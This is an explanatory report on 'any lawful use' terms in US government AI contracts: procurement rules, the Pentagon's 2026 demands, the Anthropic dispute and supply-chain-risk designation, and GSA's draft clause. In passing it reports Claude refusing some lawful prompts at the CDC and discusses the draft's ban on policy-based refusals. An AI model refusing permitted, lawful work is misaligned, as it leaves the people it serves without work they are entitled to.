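# "Any lawful use" terms in US government AI contracts

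## How the US government buys AI and whose terms apply

An "any lawful use" term lets the government use an AI system for any purpose the law allows, even if the supplier's policies forbid it. Most AI companies publish a usage policy that sets rules for what customers may do with their systems, and these rules can be stricter than the law. For example, a company might forbid customers from ever using its model to track individuals, although some tracking is legal. That ban would not bind an agency whose contract contains an "any lawful use" term.

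The Defense Department, or Pentagon, pressed for "any lawful use" terms in January 2026. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause with similar wording for civilian contracts. GSA dropped the wording from a revised draft in June, and a clause took effect in October. These actions were based on purchasing rules and AI policies that mostly dated from 2025 or earlier.

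### The buyers and their rulebooks

GSA negotiates contracts through which much of the US government buys goods and services. Its best-known program is the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a standing catalogue of contracts. A company agrees prices and terms with GSA once, and agencies then place orders under that contract without negotiating a new one. Under the FAR Council's *Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), agencies should generally buy from an existing government-wide contract, such as one on the MAS, if it meets their needs.

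The FAR Council is the interagency body responsible for the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing. The FAR contains numbered clauses that contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, put into contracts. Agencies add their own supplements, such as GSA's GSAR and the Pentagon's DFARS. In a January memorandum, GSA (2026) explained that GSAR numbers follow the FAR's with a 5 in front, and that a 70 marks a rule with no FAR counterpart. The AI clause that GSA drafted in 2026, GSAR 552.239-7001, is therefore a contract clause (part 52) on information technology (part 39) with no FAR counterpart.

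### Rulemaking, class deviations and refreshes

Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the slowest and most open way to change contract terms. It applies to procurement rules that significantly affect people outside the agency or impose significant costs on contractors. *Publication of proposed regulations* (2019), a section of the U.S. Code, requires the agency to publish the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and accept comments for at least 30 days. The rule normally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication. An agency can waive these steps in "urgent and compelling circumstances", but the rule is then temporary and the agency must still open a 30-day comment period.

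A class deviation, which is an agency's authorised departure from the FAR for a whole class of contracts, is quicker. The FAR's section on *Class deviations* (2026) lets the head of a civilian agency, or a designee, approve one after consulting the chair of a council of civilian agencies, and the official can skip the consultation if time is short. The section does not require public comment. Under the section, an agency that knows it will need the departure permanently should propose a change to the FAR itself, if appropriate.

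In 2025 this exception became the usual method. After President Trump ordered the FAR simplified in April, the FAR Council issued model class deviations to replace every part of it and left formal rulemaking for a second phase. GSA did the same with the GSAR. In its January memorandum, GSA promised "a full notice and comment period" later and offered a feedback form in the meantime.

GSA adds new wording to the MAS through a refresh. It amends the standing solicitation, the document companies respond to when bidding for a place in the catalogue, and sends every existing contractor a "mass modification" containing the same changes. The legal authority for the new clauses comes from outside the refresh, such as from a statute, a finished rule or a class deviation, so text that never went through rulemaking can enter thousands of contracts within months.

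GSA invites public comment at this stage as a courtesy. In a notice for one planned refresh, GSA (2023) gave industry ten business days to comment on the draft and said it would consider the comments but did not commit to answering them. Refresh 30 in autumn 2025 followed that pattern. *Total GSA Schedule Makeover* (2025), by the law firm McCarter & English, counts 94 affected clauses and provisions: 53 replaced, five added and 36 deleted. GSA used its deviation authority to make the changes, which it announced on 17 October. It took comments until 31 October and planned to give contractors 90 days to accept.

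A standard commercial contract can change only by written agreement of both parties, so each contractor formally consents to new terms, but refusing them can put its government business at risk. GSA's *Modification and mass modification guidance* tells contractors that they must sign within 90 days and that unsigned changes will reappear in the next modification. GSA's *Administrative Notice for MAS Refresh 19 and Upcoming Mass Modification* (2023) warned that a contractor who missed the deadline might lose access to GSA's online tools or face cancellation. Contracting officers can grant exceptions but often refuse, according to the law firm Venable in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Venable also says that GSA once threatened to cut off new orders to contractors who had not accepted its vaccine mandate.

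### The seller's licence and the order of precedence

When the government buys ordinary software, it starts from the seller's terms. This preference comes from the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which tells agencies to buy commercial products where they can. According to the Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), a contractors' association, the act limits the clauses in a commercial contract to those needed to carry out laws or executive orders and those consistent with customary commercial practice.

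Under the FAR's section on *Computer software* (2026), agencies buy commercial software under the licences that sellers customarily offer the public, and they get only the rights those licences grant. A usage policy that forms part of the licence therefore binds a federal agency much as it binds any other customer. The licence must be consistent with federal law and must "otherwise satisfy the Government's needs", and the second condition is broad. An agency that decides it needs more rights can ask for them, but sellers generally should not have to give up rights to use or modify their software "except as mutually agreed to by the parties".

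GSA calls these seller's terms "commercial supplier agreements", which include terms of service and end-user licences. If such an agreement conflicts with another part of the contract, the order of precedence determines which one applies. GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026) ranks supplier agreements fourth, below the schedule of what the government is buying, certain paragraphs on matters such as payment and disputes, and one FAR clause that collects requirements from statutes and executive orders.

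In 2016, GSA proposed ranking vendors' commercial terms lower in the order that decides which contract terms prevail in a conflict. Two commenters objected that terms no law required would then override standard commercial ones, such as a company's ordinary warranty. One of them argued that this contradicted the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. GSA dropped the change in response and explained why in *Unenforceable Commercial Supplier Agreement Terms* (2018).

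In the 2025 overhaul, the FAR Council's new text ranks "other contract clauses" as a group third and addenda, which usually contain the seller's licence, fourth. If a usage policy forbids an activity but a contract clause permits every lawful purpose, the clause prevails under this ranking. Without such a clause, the usage policy stands. BSA, a software trade group, later asked the FAR Council to name the clauses that would outrank licences, because only one did under the older text.

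GSA adopted the overhauled text starting 3 November 2025, but the GSAR still showed the older ranking in June 2026. Drafters can avoid doubt by writing a precedence rule into the clause itself, as GSA did in its March draft.

Even where the seller's licence prevails, the seller has less control over its terms than it would with a private customer. Under GSA's standard terms, a seller needs the government's signature to change the government's rights after award, so a seller that tightens its usage policy mid-contract cannot enforce the new version unless the government signs. If the seller believes an agency has broken the policy, it cannot suspend service for that reason. It must keep performing and pursue a claim under federal disputes law.

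Because of these duties, a supplier has the most freedom to set limits before it signs a contract. Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to identify objects in drone footage, is an example. More than 3,000 Google employees asked management to cancel the company's part in the programme, and management declined. The contract is not public, but in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* the lawyer Roland Trope argues that Google probably had no right to cancel, and that stopping work would also have damaged the performance record that agencies consult before awarding contracts. Google finished the work and did not seek the follow-on contract.

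Many AI developers are not parties to the government's contract, because an agency may buy a model through a reseller or as a component of another company's product. Government lawyers deal with this through flow-down, a prime contractor's duty to pass a contract term on to its subcontractors. A prime contractor that promises the government broad rights of use must first obtain them from the developer. If the developer refuses, the prime contractor can lose the sale, so the developer can come under pressure to accept terms from a contract it never signed.

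### Three places where a limit can sit

Contract terms govern what a customer may do with an AI system, but they do not determine how the system will respond to a request.

The supplier writes the usage policy, but the parties can negotiate exceptions to it, and a higher-ranking contract clause can override it without changing the software.

A filter is software, separate from the model, that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. Instructions are standing directions that the operator, meaning whoever runs the service, sends to the model along with the user's words. The operator may be the developer, a cloud company that hosts the model or a contractor that has built a product on it, and can change both filters and instructions, usually without retraining the model. An agency that builds its own application can write its own instructions but often has no access to the developer's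 filters.

During training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the model more likely to comply with some requests and decline others. Changing this behaviour requires access to the weights and the means to retrain the model. For most leading commercial models, only the developer has both. If the developer has published the weights, an agency or its contractor can do the retraining. Retraining changes how likely a model is to decline a request, so even a willing developer may be unable to promise that the model will never decline a certain kind of lawful request.

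An agency could have a contractual right to use an AI model for any lawful purpose and still have lawful requests refused because of the system's filters, instructions or training. Whether such refusals breach the contract depends on its wording. A term may only remove the supplier's restrictions on use, or it may also require the supplier to deliver a system that complies with lawful requests, which demands much more of the supplier.

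The agency cannot modify the model itself without the seller's agreement, because sellers of commercial software do not have to grant that right. The Pentagon was already aware of this gap in August 2025, when it published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems. Trope traces the concern to aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22, for which the military could not arrange maintenance as it wanted because it lacked the technical data rights.

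### The policies of 2025

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued two AI memoranda on 3 April 2025. In the White House's (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, of the office of the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers agencies' own use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to public services, safety or critical infrastructure. According to the National Law Review's summary, agencies must ensure human oversight of these systems, offer remedies or appeals to people affected, and stop or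 pause uses that don't meet the requirements. They must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. The government set these limits on itself and can relax them without any supplier's agreement.

M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchasing. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memorandum, so from the end of September 2025, and to renewals exercised after that point. It leaves out the intelligence agencies, AI for national security systems, and common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. Several of its provisions reappear in GSA's later drafts:

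- Agencies should make the most of AI developed and produced in the United States.
- Contracts must bar suppliers from training commercially available AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.
- Agencies must be able to test and monitor systems regularly, and must guard against dependence on one supplier.
- OMB encourages agencies to make suppliers "rectify behavior defined as unacceptable" and return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

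That last provision applies to the model's behaviour as well as the paperwork. But M-25-22 does not require that AI be available for every lawful purpose. If anything, it favours limits on use, since agencies are to set the scope of licences "based on the intended use of AI".

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards doctrines such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The government used its buying power to influence how models answer, which a supplier can change only through instructions, filters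 or training. The order also gave agencies a firm legal basis for putting these principles in contracts, because the 1994 act allows commercial contracts to include clauses that implement executive orders. No executive order provided that basis for an "any lawful use" term in 2025.

On 11 December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to explain how agencies should apply those principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). In Lawfare, Merve Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

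In January 2026 the Department of the Interior responded to these policies with *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which lists the terms its contracting officers should secure. They include compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles, a ban on training commercial models with government data without authorisation, rights in models developed under the contract, and correction of unacceptable behaviour. The list does not include an "any lawful use" term, so these policies did not by themselves lead the department to seek one.

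### OneGov

While OMB was writing rules, GSA was negotiating lower prices for AI. In April 2025 it launched OneGov, a programme in which it bargains with software makers on behalf of the whole government. Before that, agencies had often bought separately through resellers. In early August GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the MAS, and discount agreements followed within weeks. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google priced a Gemini package at 47 cents per agency. In September Elon Musk's company xAI offered its Grok models at 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

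The companies earned almost no revenue at these prices, but they gained federal users, some of whom would presumably stay when the discounts ended. The discounts could therefore lead to the "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor" that OMB warned against in M-25-22, although GSA reduced the risk by signing several competitors at once.

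## The Pentagon demands "any lawful use", January to March 2026

### The memorandum of 9 January

The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, made it policy to seek "any lawful use" terms when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a department-wide AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The White House's AI policies of 2025 had not told agencies to seek such terms.

Near the end of a six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth gave the under secretary in charge of purchasing 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

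Hegseth's only stated reason for the term was that usage policies might limit lawful military uses, and he cited no case in which one had. He argued more broadly for speed, describing military AI as a race and telling the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.) He wanted the military to have suppliers' newest models within 30 days of public release, and he planned to offer AI models to three million civilian and military staff through a platform called GenAI.mil. A standard term would spare the Pentagon from negotiating over each supplier's policy, though Hegseth did not say this.

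Removing usage policies does not change how models respond to requests, which Hegseth addressed separately. He barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, much as President Trump had in his July 2025 order, and asked for objectivity benchmarks within 90 days. He did not require suppliers to train their models to comply with every lawful request.

Hegseth also did not define "lawful" or say whether existing contracts had to change. The legal analysis *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) noted in February that the Pentagon had not yet published the new contract wording. It interpreted the Pentagon's policy to mean that no usage policy should restrict the department more than statutes do.

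### Anthropic's two restrictions

By January 2026 the Pentagon had been demanding "any lawful use" terms from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for several months. Anthropic later sued over what followed, and two orders in that case describe the history, mostly from undisputed facts. According to the first, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work.

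The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers had. By January 2026 that policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the second order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those bans were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

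The two bans existed only as written policy. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing them. The government's lawyers later cited a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude had declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. An "any lawful use" term would have removed the two bans but would not have prevented that kind of refusal.

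In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said that Anthropic must drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) dates this demand to September and calls it an abrupt change, saying the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions until then. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

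### The negotiation

From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. On weapons, he said Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. His main objection on surveillance was that AI makes some kinds possible "that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email of 15 January, he said the proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

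Michael called the restrictions "just not workable", according to The Next Web (2026), which reported the emails after they entered the court record. He rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei replied that American law permits some domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove" the limits he was trying to keep.

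In an interview with Pirate Wires, Michael called both issues "red herrings". One of Amodei's worries was that the government could lawfully buy publicly available data and use AI to work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. Michael answered that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, and asked why the Pentagon could not. His reply suggests that the Pentagon did want to keep the option of analysing bought data.

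The two sides also looked at a compromise in which Claude would run only in the cloud and never on a weapon. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found this inadequate. A model in the cloud can still make battlefield decisions and send them to a weapon, so this restriction would not keep a human in control.

Their accounts differ most on whether Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. He described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic denied ever asking for such a role. It had offered a contract sentence, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, stating that its licence did not confer "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making".

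Missile defence was a particular source of tension. According to Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Anthropic said that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have allowed its models to support missile defence and similar uses.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. If the Pentagon had to ask for an exception, Anthropic would have had a say over that use, and a commander under attack might have no time to ask. But the Pentagon would have needed permission only for the two restricted uses. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on operational decisions.

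Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael complained to reporters that an AI company could not sell to the department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things". Michael later gave the publicity as one of the reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk.

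### The ultimatum and the refusal

On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. The only detailed account in the court record comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure.

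Hegseth ended the meeting with a deadline. Anthropic had until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would do one of two things:

- It would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier threatens national security, and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency.
- It would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies to meet national defence needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

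By then Anthropic was in a weak bargaining position. The Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only one of the four not supplying a new internal military network. OpenAI began its own talks with Michael the day after the meeting and soon agreed to "all lawful purposes", with its own technical safeguards.

The Pentagon made what it called its "best and final" offer before the deadline, according to *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026). Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said publicly that the department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" and would not "let ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". He did not explain what those purposes would include.

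Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote, "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. As far as he knew, the two restrictions had not slowed the military's use of Claude.

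Amodei's statement shows that the disagreement over weapons was narrow. He supported partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He objected that current models were too unreliable to power them and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

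His example on surveillance was that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole population. Under an "any lawful use" term, Anthropic would have no contractual ground to object.

Amodei also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He said that if the Pentagon preferred another supplier, Anthropic would help with the transition and keep its models available for as long as necessary. O'Brien (2026) reported the next morning, in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, that the company was not walking away from the talks.

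### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

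A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He said he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". But he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

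The President's order went well beyond the original dispute. Most civilian agencies have no use for autonomous weapons, and the district court observed that the order would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was broader still, because it covered private business unrelated to the government. When the court asked about the ban on 24 March, the government's lawyer said that Hegseth's statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and could not explain why he had made it.

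The same day, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from the MAS catalogue and from USAi.gov, a platform where agencies test AI models for free. GSA administrator Edward Forst said the agency supported the President in "rejecting attempts to politicize work" on national security. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, said Anthropic's $1 OneGov agreement was also over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

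GSA dropped Anthropic from the civilian market because the company had refused the military's terms, although GSA had no "any lawful use" clause of its own at the time. GSA restored Anthropic's access after a court paused the President's order on 26 March.

The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that Friday, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise it on Saturday. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor), so the order also affected contracts that Anthropic had not signed itself.

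### How the Pentagon made the designation

Hegseth had announced the designation on 27 February, but the Pentagon produced the legal documents the following week. It relied on two statutes. The first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence and commanding forces. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, covers government purchases of information technology more generally. A finding under it can also lead an interagency council to consider excluding the supplier from the whole government.

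Both laws are about sabotage. Section 3252, for example, targets adversaries who might sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Under each law, the secretary must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Michael, who had led the negotiations for the Pentagon, wrote the risk analysis, a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He said that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable" business problem to "an unacceptable national security threat" during the talks, because it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an approval role in operations and behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation, even though the existing contract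 clearly allowed that use.

Michael later explained to the court that the last accusation was based on a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

Michael also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government did not rebut this evidence. Michael's argument about contract terms is therefore stronger, but it is hard to see how openly insisting on a contract term amounts to a risk of sabotage. A federal appeals court described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, in a summary that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines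 to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Two senior officials, the under secretary for purchasing and the chief information officer, had jointly recommended it on the basis of Michael's analysis. Section 4713 normally requires the Pentagon to send the supplier such a recommendation, with the information behind it, and allow 30 days to reply before the secretary decides. The secretary can act first if "an urgent national security interest" requires it. Hegseth invoked this exception in a single sentence without explaining the urgency. He also wrote to several congressional committees, as section 3252 requires, but neither those letters nor the other documents list the less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.

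Anthropic did not yet know about the determination and was still negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Later that day, Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, one under each statute and both dated 3 March, notifying it that the designation was in effect. The letters did not include the factual basis for the designation. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon first disclosed the determination and Michael's analysis on 19 March, after the company had gone to court.

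Amodei announced on 5 March that the notice had arrived. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the designation applied only when customers used Claude "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts, so most of Anthropic's customers were unaffected. This was a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had posted on 27 February. Also on 5 March, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei and Michael were negotiating again.

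The Pentagon's chief information officer sent the department's leaders a memorandum telling them to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies. The district court dates the memorandum to 5 March, while Anthropic dates it to 6 March.

Anthropic challenged the designation on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute, and the courts later reached opposite results. The Pentagon also cancelled the July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million.

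## What the draft of 6 March 2026 required

On 6 March 2026, the day after Anthropic announced it had received the Pentagon's designation, the *Financial Times* reported that the government was preparing an "any lawful use" term for civilian contracts too. Its reporters had seen a GSA draft that would require AI companies to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for all legal purposes.

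*US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports* (Dey and Palyekar, 2026) is a Reuters summary of the Financial Times story. According to the newspaper, the draft was part of a government-wide effort to strengthen the buying of AI services and mirrored measures the Pentagon was considering for military contracts. Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, told Reuters that keeping Anthropic as a supplier would be "irresponsible to the American people" and a danger to the country. The remarks Reuters quoted did not explain the draft's terms.

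On 6 March 2026, GSA published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a nine-page draft of the clause GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA attached it to its advance notice of MAS Refresh 31 and asked for comments by 20 March. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), GSA expected to issue the refresh in March or April and give contractors 60 days to accept it.

On 19 March, after companies asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and removed the clause from Refresh 31, as a copy of its update log in iQuasar's *Draft* (2026) shows. GSA said it would consider the clause for Refresh 32 instead, but the March text never took effect. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) suggested that the original 14-day comment period might have given companies grounds for a legal challenge, because a federal statute requires a longer process for significant changes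 to procurement policy.

### When GSA wrote the draft

GSA published the clause in March, marked "FEB 2026", and later said it had written the first draft in January. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. If GSA had already written its licence by then, it was not reacting to that refusal.

The January date appears in sources written after GSA published a revised draft in June. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), a law firm's alert from June, says GSA stated that it released the initial draft in January. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, also gives January. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes two early versions: a draft clause that GSA circulated in January on Interact, its website for contractors, and an informal draft in March.

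But GSA's first notice for Refresh 31, written when it still expected the refresh in February, contains no AI clause. GSA said only that it would add "new language" to the MAS solicitation to support compliance with federal AI requirements, and cited two executive orders and three OMB memoranda. The notice does not mention a licence or lawful use. The update log shows that GSA added draft AI terms to the notice on 6 March. The most likely explanation is that GSA later counted the whole notice, including the text it added in March, as a January draft.

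GSA had probably begun work before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Trump administration drafts AI contract rules requiring companies to license systems* reports that GSA drafted the guidelines "over recent months", which fits the February marking. The Pentagon had been demanding "all lawful uses" from Anthropic since the autumn, so GSA could have borrowed the idea before the dispute ended. None of this shows when GSA added the licence, which may have been a late addition to a clause that began as rules on data and bias.

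### The licence

The "any lawful use" term is in paragraph (d)(2), which would license agencies to use the contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The licence would be irrevocable, royalty-free and non-exclusive, and would last as long as the contract.

"Irrevocable" meant that the contractor could not withdraw the licence during that time, for example because it objected to what an agency was doing with the system. The licence was not permanent, and a supplier that disliked how an agency had used its model could decline to sign another contract, much as Google did after Project Maven. "Royalty-free" meant that the government would owe no separate royalty, and "non-exclusive" meant that the supplier could still sell to everyone else. The supplier also kept ownership of the system and its base models.

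GSA's draft licence allowed agencies to operate the system through "agreed-upon methods", enter data and receive outputs, let authorised staff and contractors use it, and integrate it with other government systems. The words "agreed-upon methods" gave suppliers some protection, because a company that sold access to its model only as a cloud service presumably would not have had to hand over a copy.

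GSA did not define "lawful" or say who would decide whether a use was lawful. The agency would have decided first, since it was using the system. A supplier that disagreed would normally have had to keep providing the system during the dispute.

The term would also have applied to more buyers and products than news reports suggested. GSA defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA, which does not exclude the military, whereas the *Financial Times* described rules for civilian contracts.

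GSA told contracting officers to put the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that GSA did not define that phrase. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), the clause was meant to cover both AI that a company sells to the government and AI that it uses to carry out a contract. A consultancy that used a chatbot to help write reports for an agency might therefore have been covered. Read literally, paragraph (d)(2) would then have required the consultancy to license the chatbot to the government, even though the consultancy had no right to do so.

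### Precedence over commercial terms

Many suppliers' usage policies would conflict with a licence this broad, so GSA included a precedence rule in paragraph (b). The rule made the clause part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first in GSA's standard order of precedence. The clause would also override any conflicting "policies, requirements, terms, conditions, or commercial agreements" of the contractor or its AI supplier.

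Together, paragraphs (b) and (d)(2) would have overridden usage policies. Crowell & Moring noted that the clause would prevail even over a seller's terms that the government had previously accepted. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) concluded that a supplier's safety policies and terms of service would rank below the government's requirements.

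MAS contracts normally include sellers' standard commercial licences, but the draft "includes no reference" to them, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). In 2018 GSA dropped its plan to rank commercial terms lower. Baker Botts described the March draft as reversing a decade of effort to accommodate commercial software terms.

### The contractor's responsibility for its AI supplier

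Many companies that sell AI products to the government use a model that another company developed. GSA called the other company a "Service Provider", which covered anyone who "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system" without being a party to the contract. Under paragraph (c), the contractor would be responsible for ensuring that its service providers followed the clause.

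GSA did not require contractors to copy the clause into their supplier contracts, so Crowell & Moring's lawyers did not consider it a mandatory flow-down. The lawyers still expected contractors to pass on many of its requirements, because otherwise contractors would be liable for suppliers that had not agreed to them. Letson and his co-authors warned in March that commercial suppliers might be "unwilling or unable" to change their standard terms.

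GSA also worded several duties as though they bound service providers directly, for example "The Contractor and Service Provider must". But a contract generally binds only those who agree to it. Paragraph (b) could settle a dispute between the government and the contractor over a supplier's usage policy, but it could not take away the supplier's rights against the contractor. If an agency used a model in a way the supplier prohibited, the supplier could still close the contractor's account.

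Gibson Dunn's lawyers saw three options for a contractor that relied on someone else's AI. The contractor could confirm that the supplier could meet every requirement, keep the AI out of government work, or switch suppliers.

### Which refusals the draft would have banned

GSA's March draft went further than Hegseth's January memorandum because it covered refusals as well as usage policies. Under paragraph (d)(2)(ii), an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies". GSA specified that the ban did not "require retraining of the model or alteration of model weights".

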